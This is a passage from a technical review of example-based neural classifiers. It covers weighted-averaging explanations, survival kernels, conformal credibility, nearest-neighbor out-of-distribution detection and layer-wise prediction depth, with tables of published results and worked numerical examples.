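| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
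| Adult Income | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Covertype | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Lending Club | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Subjectivity | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| IMDB | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Amazon | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On Fashion MNIST, the nearest image has the predicted label 95% of the time, so a short explanation nearly always agrees with the prediction. On Stack Overflow, the nearest question title has a different label from the prediction in 19% of cases, and the 100 nearest still point to another label in 11%. For those titles, the prediction depends on the combined weight of many examples farther away, and a list of the ten nearest would mislead the reader about which label the model predicted.

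Agreement also means less when there are few classes, because two unrelated classifiers agree about half the time with two equally common classes but only 5% of the time with 20. The 0.81 on Stack Overflow, which has 20 classes, is therefore further above chance than the 0.85 on Adult Income, which has two.

The four datasets where the nearest example agrees less than 90% of the time are also the four where DWAC is least accurate. Card and colleagues do not report agreement separately for right and wrong predictions, but *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025) does so for a related classifier, which compares each input with a set of learned vectors called memories. The nearest memory's label matches the full model's answer on 98% of inputs, with a match of about 99% when the model is right and about 70% when it is wrong. Because the memories are not training examples, these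 figures may not carry over to DWAC. If they do, short explanations of DWAC's predictions are least faithful for its mistakes, which users most need to catch.

Matching the full model's label usually takes fewer training examples than guaranteeing the match. In the example with five stored items, the two nearest were enough for a guarantee because together they outweighed the rest. Suppose instead that class A leads by 30 after the 100 nearest examples, and that 50,000 others have a weight of 0.001 each. Those others have a total weight of 50, which would overturn the lead if they all belonged to class B. They rarely do, so the 100 nearest usually give the same label as the full model. Card and colleagues report that most test inputs need a substantial proportion of the nearest training examples before the label is certain.

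"Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers" includes no user study, so its results measure how faithful the explanations are to the model, not how useful they are to people. The paper also acknowledges that it remains difficult to explain why the network gave the training examples the weights it did. Where the training data are private, it suggests showing only the weights and labels.

### Shrinking the store to make short explanations exact

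Predicting from fewer examples also gives a short explanation. *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (Wang and Sabuncu, 2022) uses nearly the same classifier for images, with representations of 128 numbers. Its weights depend on the distance instead of its square, so they fall more slowly at long distances. For the five examples above, $P(A)$ would be 0.57 instead of 0.67.

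Training compares each image with a random set of labeled images that includes at least one from its class, so no image lacks a same-class partner. After training, the user can compare a new image with anything from the whole training set down to one real image per class, whichever is closest to the class's average representation. The table gives error rates in percent for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network.

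| Dataset | Softmax | All training images | One image per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 27.8 |
| Birds (200 species) | 49.8 | 47.0 | 47.8 |
| Dogs (120 breeds) | 37.4 | 38.1 | 39.0 |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 47.0 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| Aircraft (100 models) | 49.4 | 39.9 | 40.0 |

Storing one image per class raises the error by less than one percentage point over the full set. The explanation is then short and complete, because the prediction depends on no other stored images. On the bird images, classification took 4.05 milliseconds, against 7.76 with the full set and 4.00 with softmax. But every explanation draws on the same 200 images. A user can see which typical bird the new one resembles, but can no longer see that an unusual or mislabeled training image affected the answer. Wang and Sabuncu suggest using a small store for routine predictions and the full one to investigate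 doubtful cases.

On the small datasets, most of weighted averaging's calibration advantage over softmax disappears with temperature scaling, which divides the softmax scores by a single number fitted on validation data. Before scaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on birds is 20.2 points for softmax and 3.3 for weighted averaging with the full set. After scaling both models, the gaps on birds are 2.7 and 2.5 points, and on aircraft softmax is slightly better, at 4.4 against 5.2. Weighted averaging still has lower error rates on birds, flowers and aircraft.

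Weighted averaging also makes it easy to calculate what each stored example contributes. Wang and Sabuncu define the support influence of an example as the change in the loss when it is removed from the store. In the five-example case, removing the nearest A lowers $P(A)$ from 0.67 to 0.46, so the label changes to B. Removing the nearest B raises $P(A)$ to 0.90. For a misclassified daisy, the sunflowers most similar to it were also the most harmful examples by this measure. The calculation requires the true label, so it can diagnose known errors but cannot check a new prediction. It also removes the example only from the store, so the network's weights still reflect training on it.

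### Attention over stored examples

*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) weights training examples by a learned measure of relevance. Its network computes a query vector for each new input, and a key vector and a value vector for each stored example. The dot product of query and key gives the example a score, and a normalization step turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The network then adds up the weighted value vectors, and a linear layer converts the sum into class scores.

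ProtoAttend differs from DWAC in its last step. DWAC adds up labels, so a stored example labeled "cat" can only increase the probability of "cat", whereas ProtoAttend adds up vectors, so the same example can also raise the score for "dog". ProtoAttend's weights therefore show how much each example contributes to the mixture, but not which class it supports.

Arık and Pfister also counted how many examples it takes to reach a given share of the total weight. With softmax normalization, every example gets some weight, as in DWAC. Sparsemax, an alternative, sets low weights to exactly zero. For scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Another variant adds a training penalty for spreading the weight over many examples.

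| Dataset | Normalization | Accuracy (%) | Examples for 50% of the weight | Examples for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Softmax | 94.42 | 712 | 2,702 |
| Fashion MNIST | Sparsemax | 94.42 | 4 | 11 |
| Fashion MNIST | Sparsemax with penalty | 94.47 | 1 | 2 |
| Adult Income | Softmax | 85.64 | 2,263 | 12,419 |
| Adult Income | Sparsemax | 85.58 | 20 | 67 |
| Adult Income | Sparsemax with penalty | 85.41 | 3 | 7 |

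The ordinary networks without stored examples reached 94.74% and 85.68%, about 0.3 points higher than the shortest lists. The softmax rows also suggest that a top-five list may account for little of a DWAC prediction. The values of 0.999 for the income case make it likely that thousands of examples have almost the same weight, and if so, any five of them hold well under 1% of the total.

Arık and Pfister observed that when only one or two examples determine the decision, those examples sometimes look less like the input. Training on CIFAR-10 took 4.45 times as long as ordinary training, mainly because each step also updates the network through a large sample of stored examples.

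*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) compares a weighted softmax layer with one based on a radial basis function, which, like DWAC's kernel, depends on distance. The two layers reached similar test accuracies, 59.4% and 58.8% respectively, after a single pass through the CIFAR-10 training images. One pass is too little training to compare these results with DWAC's 89.7%.

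### Survival analysis

The most direct successors to deep weighted averaging predict the time until an event such as death. The main difficulty is that many patients are still alive when a study ends or when doctors lose contact with them. Their records are censored, meaning that they give only a minimum survival time, so a weighted average of survival times would have no value to use for these patients.

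*Deep Kernel Survival Analysis and Subject-Specific Survival Time Prediction Intervals* (Chen, 2020) combines a learned kernel with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard way of handling censored records. At each time of death, the method divides the weight of the patients who die by the total weight of those still under observation. Suppose the kernel gives four past patients weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The first dies in month 3, the second leaves the study in month 5, the third dies in month 8 and the fourth is alive after a year. The estimated chance of surviving month 3 is 1 − 0.9/2.0, or 0.55. The second patient counts in that calculation but has left the study by month 8, when only the last two patients remain and the chance falls to 0.55 × (1 − 0.3/0.5), or 0.22. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) describes the training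 cases behind such a prediction as its evidence.

*Survival Kernets* (Chen, 2022) makes the method practical for large datasets by compressing the store. The algorithm goes through the training representations one by one and keeps a patient as an exemplar only if no other exemplar lies within a chosen distance. Every other patient joins the cluster of the nearest exemplar, and the store keeps only each cluster's counts of deaths and of people still at risk. A prediction is then a weighted combination of a few clusters, each with its own survival curve. Chen tested this on datasets of up to about 3 million records, and it ranked patients by risk nearly as accurately as the best competing models, or more accurately.

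Survival kernets also ignore any exemplar beyond a cutoff distance. If no exemplar is close enough, the model returns the survival curve of the whole training population. This addresses the problem in the last column of the five-example table, where the distances grew but the probability did not change. A cutoff of 2 would exclude all five examples, and the model would return the population average instead of 67%. That average still looks like an ordinary forecast, so the software has to indicate that it is not specific to the patient.

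Chen proves a bound on the prediction error for a special case of the model. The proof assumes that the network learned its representations from separate data and that these meet certain regularity conditions. A variant that adjusts the cluster counts by further training is significantly more accurate in practice, but the proof does not cover it.

Shen and Chen extend survival kernets to competing risks, where several events could happen and only the earliest counts. They keep DWAC's weight, $\exp(-\|h-h_i\|^2)$, and compare their model with seven others on four datasets. They score the models with a concordance index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of risk. For death among patients with a liver disease, their model scored 0.841 and the best, an ensemble of decision trees, scored 0.872. For death from cardiovascular disease among breast cancer patients,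 their model scored highest, at 0.860, only 0.002 above the tree ensemble. No model was best on every dataset.

The explanations describe groups of patients. In data from a long-running heart study, the highest-risk of the five largest clusters has an estimated 0.89 probability of death from cardiovascular disease. Its members tend to be older smokers with high blood pressure and a history of heart disease. A doctor can compare a new patient with that description more easily than with thousands of records, though the description leaves out differences among the cluster's members.

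## Conformal credibility compared with softmax confidence

In the three-layer cat example, 4 of the 15 neighbors have a label other than "cat". Whether 4 is a lot depends on the scores in the calibration set. Papernot and McDaniel used 750 calibration images for MNIST and SVHN, and 850 for the traffic signs because there are more classes. They took these images from the test data and excluded them when measuring accuracy.

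### P-values from a calibration set

If $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ are the scores of the calibration examples with their recorded labels, the p-value of label $j$ for input $x$ is:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{n}$$

Suppose 20 calibration photographs have these scores:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

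The new photograph's scores were 4 for cat, 12 for dog and 14 for fox. Six of the 20 calibration scores are 4 or more, so the p-value of cat is 6/20, or 0.30. This means that 30% of the calibration photographs fit their own labels no better than the new one fits "cat". Two calibration scores are 12 or more, so the p-value of dog is 0.10, and none is 14 or more, so the p-value of fox is 0.

Credibility is the largest p-value, here 0.30. Confidence is 1 minus the second-largest, here 0.90. The two measures can differ widely. If the p-values were 0.02, 0 and 0, confidence would be 1.00 because no other label is plausible, but credibility would be 0.02 because even the best label is hardly plausible.

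Statisticians usually add 1 to both counts, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) do in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{n+1}$$

This changes the three p-values to 0.33, 0.14 and 0.05. The correction counts the new input as a member of the group it is ranked in. Without it, a p-value can be 0, which would mean that a true label never has such a high score. But an ordinary new photograph has about a 1 in 21 chance of having the highest of the 21 scores. Papernot and McDaniel leave the correction out, and so do Card and colleagues. With 750 calibration images, the correction raises a p-value by at most 0.0013, so omitting it makes little practical difference.

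Ties matter more for DkNN because neighbor counts are whole numbers. In the example, a photograph with no disagreeing neighbors has a p-value of 1, a photograph with one has a p-value of 0.70, and no value in between is possible. The formula counts tied scores as "at least as large", which raises p-values, so the method rejects true labels less often than its nominal rate.

### Label sets and empty sets

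Conformal prediction can also return a set of labels, which contains every label whose p-value exceeds an error rate $\varepsilon$ that the user chooses. With the uncorrected p-values, the set for the photograph is {cat, dog} at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, {cat} at $\varepsilon = 0.20$, and empty from $\varepsilon = 0.30$ upward. Confidence is thus the largest $1-\varepsilon$ at which the set has a single label, and credibility is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which it is empty.

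An empty set means that no label fits well enough at the chosen error rate. It always counts as an error because it cannot contain the true label, but the user can recognize it as one. Card and colleagues point out that if a user sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.20 and 20% of the sets are empty, those sets account for almost all the expected errors, so most of the other predictions are probably right.

### What the guarantee covers

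The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. The true label's score for the new input is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it falls in the top $\varepsilon$ share with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. If $\Gamma^\varepsilon(X)$ is the label set for an input $X$ with true label $Y$, then with the add-one correction:

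$$P\left(Y \in \Gamma^\varepsilon(X)\right) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The coverage guarantee holds for any network and any nonconformity score. A poor score makes the prediction sets larger but does not break the guarantee. Sets that always contain every label would satisfy it but would be useless.

The probability is an average over all inputs, so it can hide poor results for one class. Suppose five of the 20 calibration photographs are foxes, with scores of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 13. At $\varepsilon = 0.20$, the rule rejects a label with a score of 6 or more. It would keep the true label for 16 of the 20 photographs, exactly 80%, but those 16 would include every cat and dog and only one of the five foxes.

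Ranking each candidate label only against calibration examples of that class gives a separate guarantee for every class. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) calibrates its language models this way. The method requires far more calibration data. With five calibration examples of foxes, the smallest possible corrected p-value for "fox" is 1/6, so at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ every label set would include "fox". Papernot and McDaniel compare each label with the whole calibration set, which for traffic signs has 850 examples, or only about 20 per class.

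The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a user has only one. Bates and colleagues show that, at a nominal error rate of 10%, an unlucky set of 100 examples can easily produce a true error rate above 15%, while a rate above 12% is very unlikely with 1,600 examples. The formula behind these figures gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points with 750 examples, if the scores have no ties. They also give corrected p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 examples, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

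Exchangeability fails if developers use the calibration examples to make choices about the model. Card and colleagues also use their calibration set to decide when to stop training, which could make its scores slightly too favorable. In their test on Fashion MNIST, the share of label sets containing the true label was close to $1-\varepsilon$ but did not exceed it, although the guarantee is for at least that share. This small shortfall may be due to chance. Vellore and Jha remove misclassified examples from the store of neighbors but never from the calibration set, because the model will also misclassify some new inputs.

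The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to out-of-distribution inputs, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration set. It does limit false alarms on in-distribution inputs. Credibility is never lower than the true label's p-value, so at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these inputs can have a credibility of $\varepsilon$ or less. Whether out-of-distribution inputs have low credibility depends on the nonconformity score and has to be tested experimentally.

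### Why credibility is not a probability of being right

When no scores are tied, the true label's p-value is roughly uniform between 0 and 1 over ordinary inputs, and credibility equals that p-value whenever the prediction is right. An accurate classifier's credibility is therefore below 0.1 on about a tenth of ordinary inputs and below 0.5 on about half, however easy the task is.

DkNN classifies 99.1% of MNIST images correctly. Suppose about 10% of the images have a credibility below 0.1. Even if all the misclassified images, 0.9% of the total, were in that group, 91% of the group would still be classified correctly. A digit with a credibility of 0.05 is among the 5% least typical, but its predicted label is probably still correct.

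Papernot and McDaniel test credibility with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against the score. A perfectly calibrated probability gives a diagonal line. They acknowledge that softmax confidence looks closer to the diagonal than credibility does, but point out that softmax confidence is almost always above 0.8, while credibility is spread over the whole range on a harder dataset such as SVHN.

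That reply doesn't justify the comparison. The SVHN network is right 90.6% of the time, so its confidence must average about 0.906 to be calibrated. Credibility spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, which could match the accuracy only of a classifier that is wrong half the time. The diagram therefore measures credibility against a standard that credibility was not designed to meet.

High credibility can still help identify mislabeled or ambiguous images. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test sets for images to which DkNN gave high credibility for a label other than the recorded one. They found a 4 labeled 9 in MNIST and a 5 labeled 1 in SVHN. Other images were ambiguous, such as one where a neighboring digit had been cropped. They found no labeling errors among the traffic signs.

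The conformal guarantee limits confident errors as a share of all inputs, not as a share of confident predictions. Conformal confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value. When a prediction is wrong, the true label's p-value is at most the second-largest, so a wrong prediction with at least 92% confidence requires the true label to have a p-value of 0.08 or less. This happens for at most 8% of ordinary inputs. If only a tenth of inputs reached 92% confidence, the bound would allow most of those predictions to be wrong. The guarantee therefore doesn't support Card and colleagues' expectation that 92% of predictions with 92% confidence will be right.

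### Average scores on unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested their digit networks on images from other datasets and on test images rotated by 45°. The table shows the average softmax confidence and DkNN credibility for these images.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | DkNN credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters A to J in computer fonts (NotMNIST) | 33% | 6% |
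| MNIST | Rotated MNIST digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated SVHN digits | 33% | 18% |

"Deep k-Nearest Neighbors" concludes that credibility is better calibrated than softmax confidence on unfamiliar images, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. The averages can't establish this, because the two measures have different scales. With ten classes, softmax confidence can never be below 10%, while credibility can be 0. On ordinary digits, softmax confidence is almost always above 80%, while evenly spread credibility would average about 50%. Both measures fall sharply from these levels on the unfamiliar images. Squaring every softmax confidence would also lower its averages, but would not make letters any easier to tell from digits.

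A user who sets a credibility threshold that few ordinary images fall below needs to know how many unfamiliar images it would catch. The rotated SVHN digits have an average credibility of 18%, which is not especially low, since about 18% of ordinary digits would score lower if credibility were evenly spread. A threshold of 5% would keep false alarms to 5% but might miss many of the rotated digits, and the average doesn't show how many.

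### Credibility computed from both models

Card and colleagues put softmax and DWAC on the same scale by computing credibility for both. For softmax, the nonconformity score is the negative of the label's probability. For DWAC, it is the negative of the label's total weight before the division:

$$\eta(x,k) = -\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} w(h,h_i)$$

The total weight falls when an input is far from all the training examples, as in the five-example case, where the probability stayed at 0.67. On a shared scale, ordinary inputs should have an average credibility near 0.5, and a much lower average indicates that the inputs are unusual according to the model's score.

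The clearest result comes from Covertype, a dataset of seven forest types. Card and colleagues trained both models on six types and tested them on the seventh, krummholz, the stunted trees found near the treeline. Both models classified almost all of the krummholz as spruce or fir, but the average credibility was 0.9 for softmax and 0.2 for DWAC. By the softmax score, the krummholz looked more typical of spruce and fir than examples of the six known types usually look of their own class.

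This happens because softmax probability rises with distance from the boundary between classes. An unfamiliar input can lie far beyond the training examples on the spruce side and get a probability close to 1. Its distance from the training examples does not affect the probability.

On images the difference was smaller. When models trained on Fashion MNIST classified handwritten digits, both kinds of model gave most digits low credibility, and the DWAC values were closer to zero. For CIFAR-10 models tested on Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, the main text reports a similar result, but the supplement describes the two distributions as quite similar. CIFAR-10 is a labeled subset of Tiny Images, so this is a weak test of unfamiliar inputs.

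On ordinary inputs from Fashion MNIST, using DWAC's total weight as the score produced slightly more sets with several labels, and slightly more empty sets, than using probability, at about the same error rate. When probability was the score, softmax and DWAC gave nearly identical sets. That suggests the choice of score matters more than the architecture, but the tests on unfamiliar inputs changed both the score and the architecture at once.

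### Temperature scaling and energy

Temperature scaling improves softmax confidence without using neighbors. Dividing the scores 2, 1 and 0 by a temperature $T$ of 2, for example, lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51. The predicted label never changes, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the scores.

Temperature scaling is better than credibility for estimating how likely an ordinary prediction is to be right, because its output is meant as a probability. It helps less with unfamiliar inputs. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores, so dividing every gap by the same temperature $T$ leaves all inputs in the same order. Conformal p-values computed from these confidences use only that order, so temperature scaling would not change the credibility of any input. With more classes, the order can change. ODIN, which detects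 out-of-distribution images, uses this effect by combining a high temperature with a small change to the image.

Another option is the energy score, which depends on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, $\log \sum_k \exp(h_k)$. This logarithm is 2.4 for the class scores 2, 1 and 0 and −7.6 for −8, −9 and −10, although softmax gives both sets the same probabilities. Like DWAC's total weight, the sum is calculated before the division that produces probabilities, but it requires no stored examples.

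### Distance to the k-th neighbor

DkNN counts the labels of the nearest neighbors and ignores how far away they are. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) instead use only the distance. They take the representation from the next-to-last layer, rescale it to length 1 and measure the Euclidean distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. An input counts as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images, which requires no unfamiliar examples.

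The distance to the 50th nearest neighbor estimates how densely the training examples fill the region around the input, with a larger distance meaning a sparser region. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding this distance matches the best possible detector based on the estimated densities. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions, which may not be true of real ones.

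The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each detector wrongly accepts, so lower is better. For each training set, all three detectors use the same network, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Energy | k-th neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of five datasets | 57.67 | 38.02 | 29.15 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (species) | 54.99 | 55.72 | 59.77 |
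| ImageNet | SUN (scenes) | 70.83 | 59.26 | 68.88 |
| ImageNet | Places (scenes) | 73.99 | 64.92 | 78.15 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 68.00 | 53.72 | 10.90 |
| ImageNet | Average of the four | 66.95 | 58.41 | 54.68 |

On CIFAR-10, neighbor distance halves the error of softmax confidence. On ImageNet, its lead over softmax confidence comes entirely from the textures dataset. On the other three datasets, it wrongly accepts 68.9% of images on average, against 66.6% for softmax confidence. The energy score does better than neighbor distance on all three, and it has a higher average on a measure that covers all thresholds (86.17 against 84.37, where 100 is perfect). Much of what neighbor distance adds to softmax confidence on ImageNet is therefore available from the network's own class scores.

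The representation makes a large difference. When Sun and colleagues trained the ImageNet network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, the average error for neighbor distance fell from 54.68% to 38.47%. Rescaling the vectors mattered more, lowering the error by 61 percentage points. Ordinary images tend to have longer representation vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions, so without rescaling, ordinary images can look more isolated than unfamiliar ones.

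Images that resemble the training data remain hard to detect. With contrastive training on CIFAR-10, the detector wrongly accepted an average of 11.07% of images from the five standard datasets, but 38.83% of images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes in the same style.

The neighbor search need not take much compute. Searching a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, with $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, gave an average of 54.32%, about the same as searching all of the training images. Classifying and checking an image took 7.04 milliseconds, the same as with softmax confidence alone.

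### Outlier tests with an error guarantee

A distance threshold alone has no formal guarantee, but conformal prediction can provide one. The method of Bates and colleagues accepts any score that separates ordinary from unusual inputs, including a neighbor distance. It computes a p-value by ranking the new input's score among those of a calibration set of ordinary examples, with the add-one correction. A low p-value is evidence that the input comes from a different source than the calibration examples. Unlike credibility, the test uses no candidate labels.

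When a system tests many inputs and few of them are unfamiliar, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose it checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and flags every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less. It will flag about 495 of the 9,900 ordinary images, so even if it catches all 100 unfamiliar ones, about 83% of its alarms will be false.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs to a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values in increasing order, finds the largest position $i$ at which the p-value is at most $iq/m$, and flags the inputs up to that position. Conformal p-values depend on each other because they share a calibration set, and procedures like this often fail under dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini-Hochberg still limits the share of false alarms to $q$, on average over calibration sets. Fisher's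 method, which can test whether a batch contains any outliers, is not valid under this dependence. With three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, it raises a false alarm in about 20.5% of clean batches instead of the intended 5%.

The size of the calibration set limits what the procedure can detect. With 750 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/751. For the 10,000 images and $q = 0.10$, the procedure can't flag any image unless at least 134 score higher than every calibration example. Even if all 100 unfamiliar images did, along with the 13 or so ordinary images that would do so by chance, the total would usually be too small. With 10,000 calibration examples, only ten images would need to score that high.

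### Language models and newer scores

Vellore and Jha apply neighbor-based conformal prediction to BERT and RoBERTa, language models that turn text into representations. The models have 4 million to 355 million weights, which is small by current standards. The method, CONFIDE, uses one layer, which the user selects. A label's nonconformity score is the average cosine distance to the $k$ nearest examples with that label, divided by the average distance to the $k$ nearest examples with other labels.

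If a sentence lies at an average distance of 0.2 from the nearest positive reviews and 0.5 from the nearest negative ones, the score for "positive" is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A sentence unlike any review might lie at 0.90 and 0.95, for a score of about 0.95. Most calibration scores would be lower, so the unfamiliar sentence would have low credibility even though "positive" is the closer label. DkNN's count would give both sentences the same score if their neighbors had the same labels.

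On standard language tasks, CONFIDE raised accuracy by up to 4.09 percentage points, with the largest gain on the smallest model. Vellore and Jha also take the label sets that contain the true label, measure their average size as a share of all labels, and subtract it from 1. On this measure, CONFIDE scored up to 5.40% higher than baselines built on softmax confidence. Early and middle layers often gave better results than the last one, which supports Papernot and McDaniel's decision to use layers before the output.

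Softmax-based scores have also changed since 2018. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) criticizes the plain probability score because it tends to produce prediction sets of similar size for easy and hard inputs. Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS), a common alternative from 2020, scores a label by the total probability of the labels ranked above it. If the probabilities are 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, the scores are 0, 0.67 and 0.91. The 2026 paper adds energy-based versions.

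*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) compares APS and two of its variants with scores based on distances. On the paper's main measure, where lower is better, a ResNet-18 on ImageNet scored between 13.7 and 16.8 with the APS family and between 10.4 and 10.9 with distances. On CIFAR-100, the APS family scored between 5.81 and 6.50, while the best distance score, which measures distances between the network's output probabilities, reached 3.12. The same kind of score applied to hidden representations reached 3.48, so the advantage of distances does not depend on using a hidden layer.

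## Tracing layer by layer where a label settles

DkNN adds up the neighbor votes from all layers, so the order of the layers doesn't affect its score. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, use that order to define an example's prediction depth. They record which label wins the vote at each layer, and the prediction depth is the layer from which the winner no longer changes.

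### Prediction depth

At each chosen layer, Baldock and colleagues find the 30 training examples nearest to an input and take their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label and every later one equal the network's final prediction. If $\hat{y}_m(x)$ is the winning label at layer $m$ and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the final prediction, then:

$$\text{depth}(x) = \min\{\, l : \hat{y}_m(x) = \hat{y}(x) \text{ for every } m \ge l \,\}$$

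Layer 0 is the input itself, so an image with depth 0 gets its final label from a vote on raw pixels and keeps it at every layer. Suppose a network predicts "bird" for a photograph, and the votes are:

| Layer | Bird | Frog | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | 12 | 18 | Frog |
| 1 | 17 | 13 | Bird |
| 2 | 21 | 9 | Bird |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | Frog |
| 4 | 27 | 3 | Bird |

Bird first wins at layer 1, but frog wins again at layer 3, so the depth is 4. The definition doesn't use the true label, so the depth is still 4 if the photograph shows a frog and the network is wrong.

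The depth also doesn't reflect how close each vote is. If two of the 16 frogs at layer 3 had been birds instead, bird would have won there by 16 to 14 and the depth would be 1.

The last neighbor vote uses the softmax probabilities and nearly always matches the network's prediction. Baldock and colleagues assign no depth to images where it doesn't, which were fewer than 1 in 10,000 in every network. They chose neighbor votes over fitted linear classifiers partly because a linear classifier could already separate all the training images after the first convolution.

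One can also compute the depth of a training image, but the stored copy of that image is then at distance 0 in every layer and always votes for the recorded label. DWAC avoids this problem in training by leaving each example out of its own prediction. Baldock and colleagues do not say whether they do the same, but their accuracy curves suggest that they do, because $k$ values of 3, 10 and 30 gave about the same accuracy on training images. If the copy voted, it would supply one of the three votes at $k=3$, and one matching neighbor among the other two would settle the result. Accuracy in the early layers would then be clearly higher at $k=3$ than at $k=30$, where the copy could only change the winner of a close vote.

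### What early settling predicts

Baldock and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and a plain network with seven hidden layers on four sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion MNIST and SVHN). For each of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each time holding out a different random tenth of the training images, so each image was in the training data of about 225 networks and held out from about 25. They also trained 25 networks per combination on the full training set.

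These networks are not very accurate. On CIFAR-10, without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), both convolutional networks reached 83% and the plain network 59%. Whether the findings hold for large modern networks is an open question that Baldock and colleagues leave to further work.

Average depth ranks the datasets in a plausible order of difficulty, from Fashion MNIST through SVHN and CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. An image also has a similar depth in different networks, especially the two convolutional ones.

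Predictions that settle in early layers vary less from one network to another. For each held-out image, Baldock and colleagues found the label that most networks predicted (the consensus class) and the share of networks that predicted it. Images with a low average depth had high agreement, and the minimum level of agreement fell roughly linearly as depth increased. High agreement did not guarantee accuracy. When the consensus class was wrong, networks tended to give the same wrong label to images that settled early.

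Because a user normally has one network, not 250, Baldock and colleagues also measured depth in a single network and agreement among 24 others with the same design. Depth still predicted agreement. In the main experiment, predictions that settled early were also more often right, so a low depth is a good sign on average, though it can accompany a confident mistake.

Depth is also related to two kinds of margin. The output margin is the gap between the two highest class scores. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that would change the predicted label, which Baldock and colleagues estimate from the scores $z$ and their gradients:

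$$\gamma \approx \min_{j \neq i} \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\|\nabla_x (z_i - z_j)\|}$$

Here $i$ is the predicted class. If the bird score exceeds the frog score by 6, and the most effective change to the image closes the gap by 3 per unit of distance, the estimate for frog is 2. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, depth has a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin and −0.69 with the logarithm of the input margin, so images that settle late tend to lie closer to a class boundary. The two findings are related, because the input margin is a score gap divided by a gradient. The first correlation also means that depth partly repeats information that the class scores provide without any stored examples.

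To test the link with margins, Baldock and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks to tell horses from deer, using very small training steps and a loss that stops decreasing once the network's answer is right. The average output margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the training images grouped by class only in the last layers. But accuracy also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, so a generally worse network could explain the late grouping equally well.

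### Four kinds of difficulty

The depth of an image can change when the image is in the training data. A held-out image settles on whatever label the network predicts. For a training image, the network has usually learned to predict the recorded label, so the depth measures how early the neighbors support that label. Comparing the two depths gives four extreme cases, which Baldock and colleagues illustrate with CIFAR-10 images labeled "bird":

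| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Kind of difficulty | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue sky |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird |

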